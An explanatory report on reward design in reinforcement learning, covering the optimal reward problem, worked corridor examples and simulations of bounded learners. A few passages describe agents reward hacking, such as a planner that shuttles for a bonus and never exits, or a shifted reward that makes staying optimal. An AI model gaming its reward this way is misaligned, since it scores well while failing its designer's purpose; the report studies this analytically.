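# Reward design as teaching: choosing rewards so that a limited learner learns quickly

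## The reward that states the task and the reward the learner is given

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent or the learner works out how to behave by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, so its learning rule uses the rewards to change its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers have used this method to train robots, industrial control systems and game players, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go.

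Reward design is the choice of the numbers a learner receives as rewards. A reward both defines the task and trains the learner, and it often does the first well and the second poorly. Giving a chess player one point for a win and nothing for anything else defines the goal exactly, but the point arrives after dozens of moves and doesn't show which of them mattered. Devidze (2024) points out in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis from Saarland University, that many real tasks also give feedback only on reaching a goal, solving a problem, or winning or losing. A reward that is zero in almost every state is called a sparse reward. The learner has nothing to learn from until it happens to reach one of the few states where the reward is not zero.

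### States, actions and values

Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

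A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of taking each action. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after two steps of waiting is worth 0.81 today. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$ and only then follows the policy. The best achievable values carry a star, and they satisfy

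$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

### The corridor

For example, a corridor has five states, numbered 1 to 5, and two actions, "left" and "right", which move the agent one state in that direction. "Left" in state 1 leaves the agent where it is. "Right" in state 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete run of the task). Every other action gives a reward of 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

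The best policy is to go right. State 5 is worth 1, state 4 is worth 0.9 × 1, and each state further from the exit is worth 0.9 times the state to its right. Going left delays the exit, so its action value is lower than that of going right in every state.

| State | Optimal value $V^*$ (take "right") | Value of taking "left" once, then acting optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6561 | 0.5905 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.5905 |
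| 3 | 0.81 | 0.6561 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.81 |

A learner does not start with this table. One that begins in state 1 and chooses each action by coin toss needs 30 steps on average to get out, against 5 for the best policy. The slowdown is mild because a wrong step sets the agent back only one state. If "left" instead sent the agent back to state 1, the average would be 62 steps, or about 2.1 million in a corridor of 20 states. Devidze refers to situations of this kind in remarking that delayed reward can, in the worst case, slow learning exponentially in the length of the delay.

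### Three kinds of learner

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after every step. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1},b)\,\big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate but, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, takes a random one. If it keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to $Q^*$.

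Convergence can be slow. With all estimates starting at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, a Q-learner in the corridor changes none of them until it first leaves through the exit, when its estimate for "right" in state 5 becomes 0.5. If it walks straight to the exit in the next episode, its estimate for "right" in state 4 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. If it keeps walking straight to the exit, the reward reaches the estimate for one more state each episode, so the estimate for "right" in state 1 first changes in the fifth.

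Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's numerical parameters in the direction that raises the expected return, and they need no table of values. In the simplest version, each action in each state has a preference score, and the policy takes actions with higher scores more often. After an episode, the learner raises the score of each action it took in proportion to the return that followed. In the corridor, with a step size of 0.1 and equal initial scores, a first episode that passes through state 5 once raises the chance of "right" there from 50% to about 52.5%. Any steps to the left along the way also get credit, because a reward eventually followed them, but less than later steps get. If an episode is cut off before the exit, the return is 0 and so is the update.

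A planner works differently again. It has a model of what its actions do, and it simulates a fixed number of steps ahead before each move. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, define the score that a planner of depth $d$ gives an action as

$$Q^d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{d-1}(s',a')\,\big], \qquad Q^0 = 0,$$

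where the reward may now also depend on the state the agent lands in. Their planner estimates $T$ by counting what happened on earlier tries, and it breaks ties at random. A planner of depth 0 therefore acts at random, and one of depth 1 grabs whatever pays most on the next step. (Depths are not comparable across papers: in Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, the count starts one lower, so that depth 0 already means greedy on the reward.)

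Such a planner chooses its actions using only what it can reach in simulation. In the corridor, a planner of depth 2 with a correct model can reach the exit in simulation from states 4 and 5, and it moves at random in the other three. Starting from state 1, it needs 14 steps on average to get out. A planner of depth 1 needs 21, depth 3 needs 9, depth 4 needs 6, and depth 5 goes straight to the exit. More experience would not help the shallower planners, because their model is already correct.

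A bounded agent has limits on its planning, memory, model, learning rule or lifetime that keep it from reaching the best possible behaviour. The depth-2 planner and a Q-learner with only three episodes to learn are both bounded agents.

### Two rewards for one learner

In most work on reinforcement learning, the learner trains on the same reward its designer uses to judge it. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, object that this conflates two roles, evaluation and guidance. One reward function expresses the designer's preferences over what the agent does. The agent also needs a reward function to drive its learning or planning, but that one is a parameter of the agent, like the step size or the planning depth, and the designer may set it to whatever works.

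In this report, the objective reward is the one by which the designer judges behaviour, and the designed reward is the one the learner trains on. Singh and colleagues call these fitness and reward, Sorg and colleagues call them objective and internal reward, and Devidze calls them original and designed reward. The objective reward is part of the problem, but the designed reward can be chosen. The optimal reward problem is to find the designed reward under which a given agent scores highest on the objective reward.

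Singh and colleagues take their terms from evolution. An animal's fitness depends on its offspring, but hunger, pain and curiosity drive its behavior, and these evolved because they tended to help animals reproduce. Under some conditions a hungry rat will explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat. Their simulations also separate fitness from the learner's reward, including in how they discount. The simulated agent learns with $\gamma = 0.99$, while its fitness is the undiscounted amount of food it eats in its lifetime. So $\gamma$, like the reward, can be part of the learner's design rather than the task, and a designer who cares about the undiscounted total may still train an agent that discounts.

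The main constraint on reward design is that the reward must not lead the learner away from the objective. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This is the reason for the old advice to reward an agent for what you want done and never for how you think it should do it. But that risk doesn't rule out other rewards that lead to the objective.

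### What the teacher knows

The teacher is whatever chooses the designed reward. It may be a person, a program, or a part of the learner that adjusts its own reward. The objective reward is always available from the start, and Bratman and colleagues use this to distinguish reward design from inverse reinforcement learning, where the problem is to infer an unknown reward from observed behavior.

Methods differ in what the teacher knows beyond the objective reward. Devidze's thesis covers three cases. In the first, the teacher knows the optimal policy and its values and fixes a reward once, before training. In the second, the teacher also observes the learner's current policy and revises the reward as that policy changes. In the third, there is no expert, and the learner must build its own reward signal from experience. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze,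 Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) addresses the second case. In each round, the teacher uses the objective reward, a target policy that is optimal or close to it, the learner's current policy, and the algorithm the learner uses to update its policy from rewards.

When a teacher already has the optimal policy, copying it into the learner is sometimes the sensible choice. But Devidze's motivating examples include educational games, virtual reality training simulators and programming exercises for beginners, where the learner is a person and the teacher can only influence them from outside.

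### Many rewards, one best policy

The teacher can choose among many rewards because different rewards can have the same best policy. Doubling every reward in the corridor doesn't change the best policy, and neither do many less obvious changes. Suppose we see an optimal policy that takes every optimal action at least some of the time, and so reveals all the best actions. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), even this policy determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, which leave the set of best actions in each state unchanged.

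An agent that picks better actions more often, without always picking the best, reveals more about its reward than an optimal agent does, because its choices also show something about how much better those actions are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for agents whose choice probabilities grow exponentially with action value, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping (adding the discounted change in some score attached to states) and by moving reward among the possible next states without changing its average. This family of rewards is much smaller than the one for optimal agents, but still infinite. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also change freely on events that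 have probability zero under the optimal policy.

For someone trying to infer a reward from behaviour, this is a nuisance. For a teacher it is freedom, since rewards with the same best policy can differ enormously in how they treat a bounded agent. The corridor shows it with a planner of depth 1 that starts in state 1 and has a correct model:

| Designed reward | Best policy | Average steps to the exit, depth-1 planner |
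|---|---|---|
| 1 for the exit (the objective reward) | always right | 21 |
| 10 for the exit | always right | 21 |
| −1 for every step | always right | 30 |
| 1 for the exit, −1 for every "left" | always right | 5 |

Multiplying the goal reward by ten does not help a planner that cannot look far enough ahead to reach it. A penalty on every step makes matters worse, because both actions then look equally bad even in state 5. But a Q-learner whose estimates start at 0 would do well with that penalty, because each action it tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to actions it has not tried. A penalty on "left" alone falls within the planner's lookahead, so the planner goes straight to the exit.

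Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal behaviour when a task is divided into episodes. Singh and colleagues remark that it does not, which is true in their simulations, where the agent's life does not divide into episodes. If we add 1 to every reward in the corridor, leaving from state 5 gives a reward of 2, while moving around inside for ever gives a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best policy is now never to leave, and an agent that follows it is reward hacking, that is, scoring highly on the reward it was given while failing the designer's purpose. This reward lacks invariance, the property that whatever is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the objective reward.

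## The optimal reward problem

A planner that looks one step ahead walks straight out of the corridor once its reward includes a penalty for going left. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the search for such rewards into an optimisation problem, and a year later Singh and colleagues wrote it in the form used here. It has four ingredients:

- an agent $A$, complete with its learning rule, its memory and all its parameters except the reward
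- a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of candidate rewards that this agent is able to compute
- a probability distribution $P$ over the environments in which the agent should do well
- a fitness function $F$ that scores a whole lifetime, for instance by adding up the objective reward.

The optimal reward for agent $A$ is then

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

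Here $h$ is a history, the full sequence of observations and actions in one lifetime, and $\langle A(r), M\rangle$ is the distribution of histories that results when agent $A$ trains on reward $r$ in environment $M$. The inner average is over chance within a lifetime, and the outer average is over environments. The reward $r$ appears only inside $A(r)$, so it affects the score only by changing what the agent does, and the amount of $r$ the agent collects is not counted.

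The corridor example has one environment. The agent starts in state 1 and plans with a correct model, and histories that reach the exit in fewer steps score better. Suppose the set contains only two candidate rewards, the objective reward and the objective reward plus a bonus of 0.5 for each move right from state 3.

| Planning depth | Average steps to the exit, objective reward | Average steps to the exit, with the bonus |
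|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | never leaves |
| 5 | 5 | never leaves |

With the bonus, the depth-2 planner goes right from states 2 and 3 as well as from states 4 and 5, where it could already see the payoff, and chooses at random only in state 1. The depth-4 planner looks far enough ahead to see that it can collect the bonus again. In state 4, going back for the bonus and then heading for the exit is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.18, against 0.9 for leaving directly, so it goes back every time and never gets out. The optimal reward in this set is therefore the one with the bonus for depths 1 to 3 and the objective reward for depths 4 and 5. This dependence on the planner is why $r_A^*$ carries the subscript $A$.

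In his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) remarks that it is not obvious why changing the reward should help a limited agent, since an agent that maximises one reward badly will usually maximise others badly too. The corridor suggests how it can help. The best policy under the bonus is to shuttle between states 3 and 4 for ever, and the depth-2 planner gets out because it is too short-sighted to find that policy. A designed reward works if the agent's attempt to maximise it scores well on the objective, even if that attempt fails.

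An optimal reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In one of Sorg's simulated worlds, eating a worm scores 0.04 and eating a fish scores 1, but to get a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it. In lifetimes of roughly 12,000 to 25,000 steps, a Q-learner has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward Sorg found for those lifetimes rewarded the agent for eating worms and heavily punished it for eating fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward did the opposite.

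### Two nested searches

Solving the problem takes a search over behaviour nested inside a search over rewards. For each candidate reward, the agent spends a lifetime in a sampled environment looking for good behaviour by its usual method, and the outer search keeps only the score $F$ of that lifetime. It averages $F$ over enough lifetimes to be reliable, then moves on to the next candidate. This can take a lot of computation. For one simulation in the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards with lifetimes of 75,000 steps, so even one lifetime per reward takes 243 million steps. Later work found ways to search with less computation.

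The two searches pick up different regularities. Suppose a coin toss before each lifetime decided which end of the corridor had the exit, and the agent started in the middle. A penalty on "left" would help in half of the lifetimes and trap the agent at the wrong end in the others. A reward for trying actions it has not taken recently could help in either case, and the agent would learn where the exit was. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the optimal reward captures what the environments have in common, together with the agent's fixed traits, while the values learned in a lifetime capture what is particular to one environment.

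Sorg designs rewards for a single environment instead of a distribution of environments. He points out that this loses no generality, because a distribution of environments is equivalent to one environment that begins by selecting among them at random.

### Why the optimum is never worse than the objective reward

Write $J_A(r)$ for the expected score of agent $A$ when it trains on $r$, and $r_O$ for the objective reward. If $r_O$ is one of the candidates, then

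$$J_A(r_A^*) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} J_A(r) \;\ge\; J_A(r_O),$$

because the largest value in a set is at least as large as any other value in it. The argument assumes nothing about the agent or the environment. Sorg adds that it still holds when the agent discounts future rewards and the designer does not.

The condition that $r_O$ is a candidate can fail, though. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the split between designer and agent as its "objective goals" case, in which the designer can observe more than the agent does. If the objective depends on something the agent cannot observe, there may be no reward computed from the agent's history that reproduces it, in which case the guarantee does not hold.

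The guarantee also covers only the true maximum. A search that estimates each score from a limited number of lifetimes can pick a reward that scored well by luck. Singh and colleagues accept this and look for rewards that beat others, not for the exact optimum. They also hold that the old advice against putting hints into a reward still applies to designers who add them by intuition, since nobody has scored those hints against the objective.

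Many rewards express the same objective, and the choice of which one to use as a baseline can affect the comparison. A Q-learner whose estimates start near 0 explores more under negative rewards, so a designed reward could do better just by being lower on average. Singh and colleagues therefore compare their best reward with the best of all rewards that give one value to an event that raises fitness and a smaller value to everything else. Sorg similarly uses the objective reward plus whichever constant works best as the baseline.

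Finally, the formula ignores the computation needed to find the reward. Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation when some reward makes the agent do better than the objective reward does. Strong mitigation also takes the search into account, so an agent that uses part of its computation to find a reward must do better than one that uses the same total amount only to find behaviour. The difference matters even in the corridor, where a designer with enough computation to lengthen the lookahead from two steps to five doesn't need a bonus.

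### Six agents

Sorg and colleagues compare six agents, A to F, to state when a designed reward helps. The designer either gives the agent the objective reward or chooses from a set of rewards that includes it. The agent's other parameters, such as its planning depth, are fixed in advance, chosen as the best from a bounded set available to the designer, or chosen as the best from an unbounded set. The unbounded set contains every possible way of choosing actions based on a history. All six agents are evaluated by the objective reward.

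For the corridor, let the fixed setting be depth 1, the bounded set be depths up to 2, and the free choice of reward be between the two candidates above. The six agents then need these average numbers of steps to get out:

| | Fixed parameters (depth 1) | Best bounded parameters (depth 2 at most) | Best unbounded parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A: 21 | B: 14 | C: 5 |
| Free reward | D: 11 | E: 6 | F: 5 |

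Agent A is the conventional agent, the one most designers build. B is the best they can do by tuning everything except the reward, and E is the best they can do by tuning the reward as well. If $X \preceq Y$ means that $Y$ does at least as well as $X$ on the objective, then

$$A \preceq B \preceq C \preceq F, \qquad A \preceq D \preceq E \preceq F, \qquad B \preceq E.$$

Each relation holds because, as with the optimal reward, the agent on the right is the best of a set that includes everything available to the agent on the left. The ordering is partial, so either B or D, for example, could be better. In the corridor, a better reward (D) beats a deeper lookahead (B), but if the bounded set went up to depth 4, B would need only 6 steps and would beat D.

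The gap between B and C is what the designer loses to the agent's limits while using the objective reward. Sorg and colleagues claim that in many environments a free reward recovers part or all of this loss:

$$B \prec E \preceq C.$$

In the corridor the bonus brings the average down from 14 steps to 6, against 5 for the unbounded agent.

They also conjecture that unbounded agents gain nothing from a designed reward, because such agents can already maximise the objective reward. The paper's wording is "no performance difference between E and F", which looks like a slip for C and F, the two unbounded agents. E is bounded, and if it always equalled F, a designed reward would make up for every limit an agent could have. In the corridor, E needs 6 steps and F needs 5. Sorg's thesis confirms the slip. It redraws the table with four agents under new letters, and there the two agents stated not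 to differ are the unbounded ones.

The unbounded set is defined so broadly that C and F are equal almost by definition. Whatever F does, some member of the set does the same when given the objective reward, so C can't do worse than F. E never beats F, so it never beats C either, which is one half of the claim about the gap. The other half is that E does strictly better than B. This depends on the agent and the environment, so experiments have to show where it holds. Sorg and colleagues could not search all the parameters an agent might have, so their own experiments mostly compare A with D.

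A designed reward is therefore less useful when the designer can choose from a wider range of agents. It also doesn't help an agent too limited to respond to rewards. For example, a planner of depth 0 takes 30 steps to leave the corridor whatever its reward is.

In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues pose the same problem for several agents with a common payoff. The designer chooses a separate reward for each agent so that the team does better than it would if every agent trained on the common payoff.

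### Evolution as the designer

In Singh and colleagues' comparison with animals, fitness is the objective reward, and pleasure and pain are the designed reward. Evolution does the outer search over many generations, and each animal does the inner search by learning during its life. An animal can't learn from its number of descendants, which comes far too late. In the words of the 2009 paper, evolved rewards turn "distal pressures on fitness into proximal pressures on immediate behavior".

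One of their simulations has food in one corner of a grid and water in another. Eating raises fitness and drinking does not, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The best reward they found penalised a hungry agent by 0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and by 0.01 if it was not. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst in this way, and the benefit was greatest when the two penalties differed by 0.04. Some other rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent drank too often and ate too little.

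This reading bears on an old question in psychology about why animals explore, play and handle objects when they get nothing for it. Psychologists call such behaviour intrinsically motivated, and behaviour driven by a specific outcome, such as food, extrinsically motivated. Clark Hull's drive theory, influential in the mid-twentieth century, traced all motivation to bodily needs, either directly or through learned association. Curiosity would then be a secondary reward, one that an animal learns to value because it has predicted food or safety. Singh and colleagues review the evidence against this. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. Learned rewards also lose their effect unless they continue to be paired with the original reward, but the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without such pairing.

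They conclude that curiosity is a primary reward, built in by evolution as hunger is. The source of the reward doesn't separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation either. The animal's own nervous system generates all its reward signals, and the pleasure of food depends on the animal's hunger, while the pleasure of a puzzle depends on something outside the animal. The two kinds of motivation differ only in degree, by how directly the behavior contributes to reproduction. Eating and sex contribute fairly directly and childhood play remotely, but all of them are only predictors of reproductive success.

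Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if its only goal were to have as many descendants as possible. An animal without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating and sex. Among the six agents, C corresponds to the first animal because it is unbounded and trains on the objective reward, and E corresponds to the second because it is bounded and trains on a designed reward. Sorg borrows another example from the two economists, who note that people can still fear a snake after learning it is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes, and a mistake can be fatal, so a general fear serves them better than their own judgement.

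The simulations show that selection for fitness alone can favour rewards for things that bring no fitness themselves. They are not evidence that animal rewards arose this way, because the programmers chose which features a reward could depend on and then tried every combination on a grid of values. The formula does not depend on any particular evolutionary process, so it is general but can't predict which rewards evolution would find.

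## Which limits of an agent a designed reward can make up for

When the candidate rewards include the objective reward, the best candidate never does worse than the objective reward, but the inequality does not show when it does better. To find such cases, Singh et al. and Sorg et al. simulated agents with known limits and searched among rewards built from a few chosen features.

### Short lifetimes

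The Boxes world of Singh and colleagues is a 6 × 6 grid in which walls separate four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, and their locations vary between lifetimes but not within one. A closed box always holds food. Opening it leaves it half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat in that step, because the food escapes when the box opens fully. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime.

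The agent is a Q-learner, and its reward can depend on whether it has just eaten and on whether each box is open, half-open or closed. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to the seven possible combinations. For each reward they also tried several step sizes and exploration rates and kept the best result. The baseline got some tuning too, so on a small scale the experiment compares B with E, the two tuned agents of the previous section.

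In the "constant" version, a lifetime lasts 10,000 steps and the boxes always hold food. In the "step" version, a lifetime lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so the agent cannot increase its fitness during the first half of its life. The baseline is the best reward that depends only on whether the agent has just eaten.

| Situation | Constant: best reward | Constant: baseline | Step: best reward | Step: baseline |
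|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

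In both versions, the best reward led to more food than the baseline, averaged over 200 lifetimes, and it encourages opening boxes. In the step version it does this with a smaller penalty, −0.01 instead of −0.05, but in a life without episodes only the difference between the two penalties affects the best policy.

The baseline learner gets −0.01 at each of the first 10,000 steps whatever it does, so it has learned nothing useful about boxes when the food arrives. By then, the learner with the best reward has learned how to reach and open both boxes, and only has to learn to eat. A box takes 10 steps on average to close, and walking to the other box takes fewer, so an agent that shuttles between the two gets more meals than one that waits. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make this so. The learner with the best reward also developed this better feeding routine, while the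 baseline learner mostly loitered at one box. With some other rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

### Short lookahead

Sorg and colleagues used a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are corridors with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 per worm. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead with a model it learns as it goes, and looking 8 steps ahead is enough from any position.

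From many positions, a planner with a shorter lookahead reaches no worm in its simulations and so moves at random. Sorg and colleagues let the reward include a bonus for actions the agent has not taken lately:

$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $\phi_E(s)$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$. The bonus is 0 for an action the agent took in that state one step ago and approaches 1 for an action it has not taken there for a long time. The search adjusts the two weights, $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$.

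In the five-state corridor, a small bonus of this kind stops the planner of depth 1 from repeating the action it took on its last visit to a state. The planner therefore spends less time retracing its steps, and its average time to get out falls from 21 steps to 13. This is slower than the 5 steps it needs with a penalty on "left", but the bonus contains no information about where the exit is.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9 and measured the results over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. The designed reward made no difference at depth 0. It also made none from depth 8 on, because the planner already acts optimally on the objective reward at those depths. The gain was largest at middling depths, and at some depths the designed reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of lookahead. Sorg expects the gain to peak at middling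 levels of other limits too.

### Missing information

In the next experiment, the agent has unlimited lookahead in the same grid but detects the worm only when standing on it. To search well, it would have to remember which corridor ends it has checked since its last meal, but it has no memory of this, and its model treats the current observation as the whole state.

With the objective reward, this agent ate 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ worms per step, or fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 0.0060 per step, about 700 times as many. After the agent eats, its learned model assigns some probability to finding food in the same place. The next worm is never there, but the planner keeps going back. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. The model also initially assumes that an untried action leaves the agent where it is, so nothing in it draws the agent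 to the other corridors.

With the best weights for the recency bonus, the agent ate 0.0745 worms per step, about 65% of the 0.1153 eaten by an unbounded agent, which keeps track of where the worm could still be. The bonus helps without changing the faulty model because $c(s,a)$ is a record of the agent's past, so the reward supplies some of the memory that the state lacks. The best weights were 0.989 for recency and only 0.147 for eating, since the bonus also has to outweigh the false expectation of food.

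Singh and colleagues report the same experiment with lifetimes of 10,000 steps. The agent ate 1.09 worms per lifetime with the fitness-based reward, 60.5 when it moved at random and 408.7 with the best reward. The agent has to keep exploring because the worm keeps moving, whereas designers usually want exploration to fade as the learner improves.

### A wrong model

An agent's model can also have built-in assumptions that don't fit the world. Sorg and colleagues gave a planner with unlimited lookahead a compact model that separately predicts the agent's location, the worm's location and the agent's hunger. They then built two worlds that break the model's assumptions.

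In the Dark Room world, two neighbouring cells in the centre look the same to the agent. The result of a move there depends on which cell the agent is in, and its model cannot represent that. With the objective reward, the agent keeps going in and out of the room on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. In the Windy world, a fan in the bottom middle cell blows away from the worm, and moves made there fail 95% of the time. The model predicts the agent's next location without using the worm's location, so it can't represent the wind's direction, and the agent keeps trying to push through. In both worlds the better plan is to go the long way round.

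The reward had two new features. One measures how wrong the model has recently been about a move. For each outcome, the agent keeps a running average of its prediction errors. If the model predicted the outcome with probability p, the error is 1 − p when the outcome happens and −p when it does not. If the model gives a move a 90% chance of success and the move does succeed 90% of the time, the errors are +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 once, so they average 0. Chance alone therefore adds little to the penalty, while a place that the model cannot represent keeps producing errors that don't average out. The other feature is a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action in a state. Without it, a penalty on model error would keep the agent from exploring, because at the start its model is wrong everywhere.

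Sorg and colleagues found the best weights for each world, and then swapped them. They also tried one set of rounded weights in both.

| Reward | Weights: eating, model error, novelty | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for Dark Room | 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
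| Best for Windy | 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25, −1, 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best possible detour | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The designed reward multiplied the harvest by 6.5 in the Dark Room and by 2.4 in the Windy world, and almost all of the gain remained after the swap. However, the two worlds are similar, with the same planner, the same kind of food and one bad spot to avoid. The bottom row shows the best agent that avoids the bad spot, which is not the best that any agent could do. Sorg notes that in the Dark Room an agent with full memory would probably walk straight through the bad spot.

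### A coarse table of values

Sorg and colleagues used Acrobot, a standard test problem they did not build. Two linked rods hang from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply torque only at the joint between them. The agent must swing the free tip more than one rod's length above the fixed joint. The objective is to finish 50 episodes in as few steps as possible, so the usual reward is −1 per step.

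The state consists of two angles and two speeds, all continuous. The Q-learner divides each into $k$ bins and estimates values for combinations of bins. Using fewer bins lets it generalise faster, because it has less to learn, but merges states that need different actions. The candidate rewards had the form $\beta_E + \beta_h h$, where $h$ is the height of the tip, from −1 to 1, with the goal at 0.5. The best reward was roughly $-0.1 + h$ for every $k$, and it beat the objective reward except at $k=2$, where the table was too coarse to make use of height. From many starting values of $k$, changing the reward helped more than changing $k$.

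Rewarding height helps because the reward then varies from step to step, so the learner can tell good swings from bad ones immediately. With a reward of −1 at every step, it has to finish an episode before its estimates can reflect which positions are close to the goal. But the best policy under $-0.1 + h$ may not be to finish. Because the learner does not discount future rewards, an agent that could hold the tip just below the line would do better to stay there, earning about 0.4 per step forever. As with the depth-2 planner in the corridor, the reward works partly because the agent isn't good enough at maximising it.

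Sorg and colleagues chose all these features by thinking about what the agent lacked. In his thesis, Sorg derives one instead. A Bayesian agent holds a probability distribution over the worlds it might be in. Ideally it would plan for how its beliefs will change as it learns, but this is intractable in general. An agent can do less computation by planning in the average of the possible worlds, but its plans then give no value to gaining information. Sorg shows that a bonus based on the variance of the agent's beliefs makes up for this, and proves bounds on how much experience the agent needs.

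### What small worlds and exhaustive search can show

One example is enough to show that some designed reward can make up for a given limit, and these experiments provide one for each limit. The searches were crude, but if a crude search finds a reward that beats the objective reward, the optimal reward does at least as well.

The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Except in Acrobot, the experimenters built each world to expose the limit and chose the features with that limit in mind. Except in the swap, they also searched for the reward in the world where they tested it. They mostly held the agent's other settings fixed. A designer who knew that the worm was hidden could have given the agent a little memory, and the score of 0.1153 shows that this would have worked better than any reward in the set.

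Exhaustive search also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With five possible values per weight, three weights give 125 candidates, but ten give almost 10 million. The Boxes search covered only seven numbers and took more than a billion steps.

### When the search uses the agent's own time

Bratman and colleagues accept that such an effort can be worthwhile if the designer then uses the reward for long enough. In their own experiments, which test for strong mitigation, the agent searches for its reward while it acts, and the search counts towards its computing time. The agent's critic picks a designed reward and judges it by the objective reward that follows, and its actor plans with the designed reward. The experiments compare this agent with an ordinary planner that uses the same computing time to look further ahead.

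In the corridor, the planner of depth 2 with a bonus in state 3 and the planner of depth 4 with the objective reward both need 6 steps on average. A full search tree has 2 + 4 = 6 simulated moves at depth 2 and 30 at depth 4. Using the bonus would therefore reduce total computation if finding it added fewer than 24 simulated moves per decision.

Bratman and colleagues found such a threshold in four tasks. When the time per decision was below the threshold, the agent that searched for rewards did better than the ordinary planner. With more time, the ordinary planner did as well or better.

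| Task | Planner | Threshold per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 3 foraging grid | Full lookahead, depth 3 to 11 | about 0.22 ms |
| Larger foraging grid with pits | Sampled tree search, correct model | about 8 ms |
| Foraging grid with dark rooms | Sampled tree search, wrong model | about 2 ms |
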